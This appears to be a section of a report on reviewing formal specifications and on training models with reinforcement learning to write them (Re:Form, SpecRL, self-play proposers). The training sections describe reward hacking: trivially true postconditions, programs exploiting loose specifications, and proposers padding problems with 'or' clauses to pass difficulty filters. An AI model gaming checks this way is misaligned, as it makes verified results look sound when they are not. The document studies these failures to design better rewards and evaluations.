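Software can help people choose which specifications to examine closely. The model that flagged 14 of the 250 Dafny specifications from Breen and colleagues (5.6%) gave reviewers a short list, but it couldn't guarantee that the other 236 were right.

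If each specification independently had a 5.6% chance of being wrong, a package of 20 would have about a 68% chance of containing at least one wrong specification. The researchers therefore also ran automatic checks, using programs that returned only a constant or an empty result. None of these programs verified in the 234 cases where the test applied.

### What to ask the author for

A reviewer can make a specification easier to read by setting a limit, before the work begins, on how much text people have to trust. The limit should cover the theorem or contract and every definition it uses, except those in a library the reviewer already trusts. Otherwise an author can shorten the theorem by moving its content into helper functions. Exporting the statement and its definitions to a single file, as the researchers in the MIP* project did, makes the total easy to count.

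When a system's specification can't be kept short enough for people to review, the author can prove a property of it that is shorter to state. *libshrincs a c implementation with a machine checked security proof* (2026) does this for digital signatures. One proof shows that a C program meets its specification, and another shows that signatures made with the specified scheme are hard to forge. The reader can then concentrate on the claim about forgery and its assumptions.

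This wouldn't reveal every mistake. A signature scheme could produce signatures that are impossible to forge and still differ from the published standard. The program would then be secure but unable to work with other people's programs. The reviewer still needs to compare the specification with the standard in some way.

Authors should also use shared definitions where they exist. The work on powerful numbers copies its definition from Google DeepMind's public collection of formal conjectures, byte for byte apart from some file markers, and records which version it used. It also proves that the full conjecture in the collection implies each of the work's more limited theorems. A reader who already trusts the collection has no new definition of a powerful number to check. The collection can contain errors too, and Buzzard suspected one in its statement of problem 124, but more people are likely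 to find an error there than in a private file.

Every specification should come with worked examples whose expected answers come from the user or a published standard. Examples are much easier to check than formulas. The simplest possible example for libcrux's specification, decompressing 0 with d = 1, exposes its wrong constant: the result is 832, which a reader can see is strange without knowing how rounding works. For IronFleet, an example in which a client sends the same request twice would have raised the question that the specification left open.

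Finally, the author should list what the proof doesn't cover. That list is long for Signal. According to Libnanews, the proofs treat the lowest-level cryptographic functions as contracts and assumptions, and they don't cover the whole app or every phone. Tom's Hardware points out that the proof probably wouldn't reveal code added to the app that copied a user's messages.

A good list of what a proof does and doesn't cover is specific. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes a system that verified the library curve25519-dalek after people had supplied the main contracts and a library of trusted facts. The paper states that the proof covers the portable version of the code but not the faster versions that use special processor instructions, so someone who runs a faster version can tell that the proof doesn't apply to it.

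A Lean project on Reservoir proves a theorem about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to its description, the theorem is weaker than a benchmark problem with a similar name. The theorem shows that n points can have more than n^(1 + C/log log n) such pairs, where the extra part of the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows. The benchmark requires an extra part that doesn't shrink towards zero, a difference most readers would have missed without the description.

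A reviewer's checklist should include speed and memory, because specifications often leave them out. Breen and colleagues took 127 solutions that Dafny had verified, translated them into Python and ran the original tests for each problem. Only 38 passed. The other 89 ran out of time or memory, partly because the translated code is slow, and none failed because of a wrong answer.

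## Training models that write their own specifications

Reviewers would have less to catch if developers trained models to write better specifications. One way is reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several answers to a task, software scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. A verifier seems well suited to the scoring because it accepts a program only with a proof that it meets the specification, but a model that also writes the specification can score well by requiring very little.

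Suppose a model has a correct sorting program and must add a postcondition. It receives a reward of 1 if Dafny accepts the result and 0 if not. The proof success probabilities below are invented for illustration. The last column uses the earlier input [0, 0, 2], which has 26 wrong outputs of length 3 with entries from {0, 1, 2}.

| Postcondition | Chance of a successful proof (illustrative) | Average reward | Wrong outputs rejected |
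|---|---|---|---|
| `true` | 99% | 0.99 | 0 of 26 |
| Sorted | 80% | 0.80 | 17 of 26 |
| Sorted, with the same values equally often | 50% | 0.50 | 26 of 26 |

Training on this reward would favour `true`, which rejects nothing.

### What models learn from the verifier alone

Yan, Che and colleagues (2025) reported this effect in *Re:Form*. They gave models Dafny programs without annotations and asked for specifications and proof hints. They first trained the models on examples, then used reinforcement learning to reward output that compiled and verified. A second version of the training also rewarded specifications at least as strong as a reference.

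| Model size (parameters) | Training | Verified | At least as strong as the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | Examples only | 33.6% | 18.0% |
| 0.5 billion | Verifier reward | 92.8% | 20.7% |
| 0.5 billion | Verifier and reference rewards | 65.8% | 30.1% |
| 14 billion | Examples only | 62.9% | 34.2% |
| 14 billion | Verifier reward | 92.6% | 37.3% |
| 14 billion | Verifier and reference rewards | 85.9% | 55.3% |

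With the verifier reward alone, the smaller model's pass rate almost tripled while its specifications hardly improved. It and the other models learned to write postconditions such as `"abc" == "abc"`, `500 <= 5000` and long conditions ending in `|| true`. A search for `ensures true` would miss all of these.

A model can also learn to exploit weak specifications that somebody else wrote. Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained models to write Dafny programs for specifications from an existing dataset. The share that verified rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but some programs exploited loose specifications instead of solving the problem. After Tan removed the vulnerable tasks and let the model retry with the verifier's feedback, the share rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. The two gains aren't directly comparable because both the tasks and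 the training changed.

### Credit for matching a reference

To give credit for strength, Yan and colleagues had Dafny try to prove two statements for every input:

- If the reference precondition holds, the model's precondition holds.
- If the reference precondition and the model's postcondition hold, the reference postcondition holds.

The first stops the model from excluding inputs the reference covers, and the second stops it from allowing outputs the reference forbids. A specification identical to the reference also earns the credit.

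One example from Yan and colleagues is a method that finds a princess in a grid. The reference specification requires the grid to contain a princess and the result to be her position. The model trained only on the verifier's verdict wrote a specification that requires only that each coordinate be between −1 and the last position in the grid. The model trained with the extra reward wrote one that also covers grids without a princess. As printed, this specification is not strictly stronger than the reference, although Yan and colleagues say it is. One clause applies when both coordinates are −1 and the other when neither is, so the specification allows (−1, 7) for any grid.

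The reward also depends on the quality of the reference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the references for this dataset, and Dafny checked only that they verified. If the reference for a sorting program requires only that the output be sorted, the model gets full credit for requiring the same, and no extra credit for also requiring that the output contain the same values as the input.

### Credit for rejecting wrong outputs

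*SpecRL* replaces the reference with tests. For each program in its training set, a model proposes inputs, and the system runs the program to get outputs. The model then suggests wrong outputs that a loose specification might allow. The default is five inputs with three wrong outputs each. A second model looks for weaknesses that the tests miss, and the system generates more tests aimed at them. After removing duplicates and tests that don't run, the researchers had about 12 tests per program.

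The system turns each specification into a predicate called `SpecCheck`. For a method with two `requires` clauses, R1 and R2, and two `ensures` clauses, E1 and E2, the predicate is:

```
predicate SpecCheck(x: int, y: int)
{ (R1 && R2) ==> (E1 && E2) }
```

If the precondition excludes an input, the implication is true for any output, so the test counts the wrong output as allowed. The model therefore loses points for a precondition that is too narrow if a test uses one of the excluded inputs.

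*SpecRL* illustrates the scoring with a method that returns the largest number in an array, or −1 if the array is empty. Contract A requires a non-empty array and a result no smaller than any element. Contract B drops the precondition and adds that, for a non-empty array, the result must be one of the elements.

| Input | Right output | Wrong output | Contract A | Contract B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
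| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 14 | Allows | Rejects |
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 100 | Allows | Rejects |
| [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] | 5 | 3 | Rejects | Rejects |
| [] | −1 | 99 | Allows | Allows |

The model receives 0.05 for producing a Dafny file, 0.15 more if it compiles, 0.30 more if it verifies, and then up to 0.50 in proportion to the share of wrong outputs the contract rejects. If both contracts verify, A scores 0.625 and B scores 0.875, so the reward still favors adding the missing rule for empty arrays. The reward is zero if the model uses `assume`, changes the program, or writes a trivial clause such as `ensures true` or `requires false`.

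The sorting example shows why the penalty for trivial clauses matters. With the same invented chances, and the 26 wrong outputs as tests, the average rewards would be:

- `true`: 0.20 + 0.99 × 0.30 = 0.50 without the penalty, and 0 with it
- sorted: 0.20 + 0.80 × (0.30 + 0.50 × 17/26) = 0.70
- the full postcondition: 0.20 + 0.50 × (0.30 + 0.50) = 0.60

"Sorted" still earns more reward than the full postcondition, which would earn more only if its proof succeeded more than about 63% of the time. A reward for strength therefore works best when the model is already fairly good at proofs.

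### Results of training with tests

The researchers started from models that Yan and colleagues had released, trained them on 4,389 programs, and evaluated them on 232 longer programs, most of which have several methods that call each other. These are the results per attempt for the 7-billion-parameter model. The first two verification figures are calculated from the percentage gains that *SpecRL* reports.

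| Training | Verified | Wrong outputs rejected | Proved at least as strong as the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 5.4% | 18.2% | 2.9% |
| Reference reward | 7.8% | 17.6% | 3.0% |
| Test reward | 10.4% | 24.3% | 5.9% |

The test reward did best on every measure, but still only 10.4% of attempts verified. The 24.3% must therefore include specifications that Dafny didn't accept, so it doesn't measure how strong the accepted ones were.

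The reference reward can give full credit to an incomplete specification. One example is `findItem`, a method that reports whether a list contains a given name. The reference specification requires only that the name be in the list if the method returns `true`, so a program that always returns `false` satisfies it. The model trained with the reference reward added a rule for names in first position, which was enough for full credit. The model trained with the test reward required `true` exactly when the name occurs anywhere in the list. Of the eight wrong outputs, the reference specification rejected two, the reference-reward model's specification rejected five, and the test-reward model's specification rejected all eight.

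The researchers also trained a smaller model with parts of the reward removed. Without credit for verifying, the model rejected more wrong outputs (29.4% instead of 22.2%) but verified less often than before reinforcement learning. This makes sense because a postcondition that is impossible to satisfy rejects every output, correct or not.

Without the tests, the model rejected fewer wrong outputs, as expected, but it also verified fewer programs. A weak contract for one method can make it impossible to verify another method that calls it, so in programs with many methods, rewarding only verification still gives the model some incentive to write strong contracts. That incentive doesn't apply to the outermost method, which no other verified code calls, and its contract is often the one the user cares about most.

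### Credit for fitting the program exactly

The equivalence check from Zeng and colleagues tests whether a specification allows any output other than the program's own, and it needs neither a reference nor test cases. They suggest pairing it with newly generated problems to produce large training sets. As a reward, though, it would favour specifications that Dafny can easily prove allow only one output. Some of the easiest to prove are those that set the result equal to the program's own formula.

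All these rewards can favour a specification that repeats a bug. For the earlier `IsLeap` method, *SpecRL* would record the wrong answer for the year 2000 as the right output. A specification that copies the faulty formula would verify and reject every altered output, earning the full reward of 1, while the correct specification would fail to verify and earn 0.20. A reference that a model wrote from the faulty code could cause the same problem.

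Gaps on untested inputs are also likely to survive training. "Sorted, with the same set of values" rejects 25 of the 26 wrong outputs for [0, 0, 2]. If this postcondition verified 80% of the time, the full one would have to verify more than 78% of the time to earn a higher reward. If none of the tests had repeated values, the weaker version would earn more even if it were only slightly easier to verify. Training could therefore leave gaps where proofs are hard and tests are rare, which may well be the unusual cases that a reviewer most needs the specification to cover.

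### Models that set their own tasks

Training needs many specifications, and people have written few, so some researchers have models write the tasks too. In self-play, a proposer writes problems and a solver practises on them.

Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Propose, Solve, Verify*, did this with Verus specifications. The solver makes ten attempts at each one, and its pass rate determines the label:

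- **Easy:** at least 80%
- **Medium:** from 20% to just under 80%
- **Hard:** above zero but below 20%
- **Impossible:** zero

The proposer gets three examples of each kind and writes equal numbers of new ones. Verus then checks whether each new specification is well formed, without a program attached. Only 47.7% of the distinct specifications passed. The solver trains only on solutions that verify, so it learns nothing from impossible tasks. Trivial tasks can stay, because the process doesn't require easy specifications to be useful.

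The practice still helped. On 78 problems from another source, the solver's success rate on a single attempt was 25.3%, compared with 11.0% for a model that practised only on the original tasks. A weak specification does less harm here than in finished software, because nobody relies on the practice programs. The solver can't pass the verifier without meeting the specification, and only in this sense is the verifier's signal "non-exploitable", as Wilf and colleagues call it. A solver can still learn to exploit weak specifications, as Tan's experiment showed.

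Their proposer follows a prompt and gets no reward for its tasks. Other systems do reward the proposer. *CompassPlay* (2026) gives a common formula, where s is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

- reward = 1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1.

This reward filters out impossible tasks and those the solver always gets right. If the solver makes eight attempts at each task, the proposer receives 7/8 for a task solved once and 1/2 for a task solved four times. The proposer therefore gets the highest reward for tasks the solver can barely solve, whether or not they are worth solving.

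In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) saw a proposer exploit a filter like this one in Lean mathematics. Their filter gives no reward for problems that the solver never solves or for the easiest 30% in each batch. Over a long training run, the conclusions of the proposed problems grew long and convoluted, and more than 80% came to have the form "A or B or C". Such a statement is weaker than A alone, since any one part can make it true, but its length can still make it hard to prove. A proposer of program specifications could do the same by joining postconditions with "or", which would make the specifications difficult enough to pass the filter while still allowing many wrong outputs.

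Their remedy is a third model, the Guide, which scores each problem on how relevant it is to an unsolved target and how clearly it is stated. The proposer's reward is the Guide's score multiplied by the difficulty score. With the Guide, the share of "or" conclusions stayed close to that of the original problems. However, the researchers wrote the Guide's instructions after a long trial run in which they looked for flaws in the generated problems, so the Guide may not help with flaws they didn't notice.

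*CompassPlay* instead rewards a task according to how practising on it changes the solver. In *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, Chen and Li (2026) propose a measure of diversity to counter the same drift towards artificial complexity. A set of tasks can be diverse or useful for training without its specifications matching what a user would want.

The difficulty remains even when a model generates the tests along with the problems. Zeng and colleagues had Claude invent about 1,900 programming problems and write both a program and tests for each. They kept the 300 problems where the program passed at least 85% of the tests. This filter removes many muddled problems, but it can keep one that Claude misread the same way in both the program and the tests.

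### What to keep out of training

Once developers reward a score, a high score is weaker evidence, because the model may have learned to raise it without improving in other ways. In *SpecRL*, the model trained with tests beat the others at rejecting wrong outputs, but the same process had generated the tests for training and evaluation. Its lead on the reference measure is more convincing because that measure played no part in its reward. It scored 5.9%, compared with 3.0% for the model trained on that measure.

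Developers should therefore set aside some wrong outputs and mutants for the final evaluation, and produce them with a method not used in training. They should also exclude from the reward any examples a user has confirmed, agreement with a second author, and the verdicts of any model that compares specifications with requests.

Proofs are a partial exception, because a certificate of strength is valid however the model learned to produce it. But while a strong specification may be a sign that the model thought carefully about the task when certificates aren't rewarded, rewarding them may mean the model has only learned to copy the program's formula.

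Developers can also make a measurement less reliable without putting it in the reward, for example by keeping whichever version of a model scores best on it. *SpecRL* avoided this by using 274 separate programs to choose between versions and running the final 232 only afterwards. A reviewer who didn't train the model usually can't confirm that a developer did this, and public benchmarks may have been in the training data anyway. Private tests based on the user's request are safer, as long as the reviewer doesn't give them to the developer for training.
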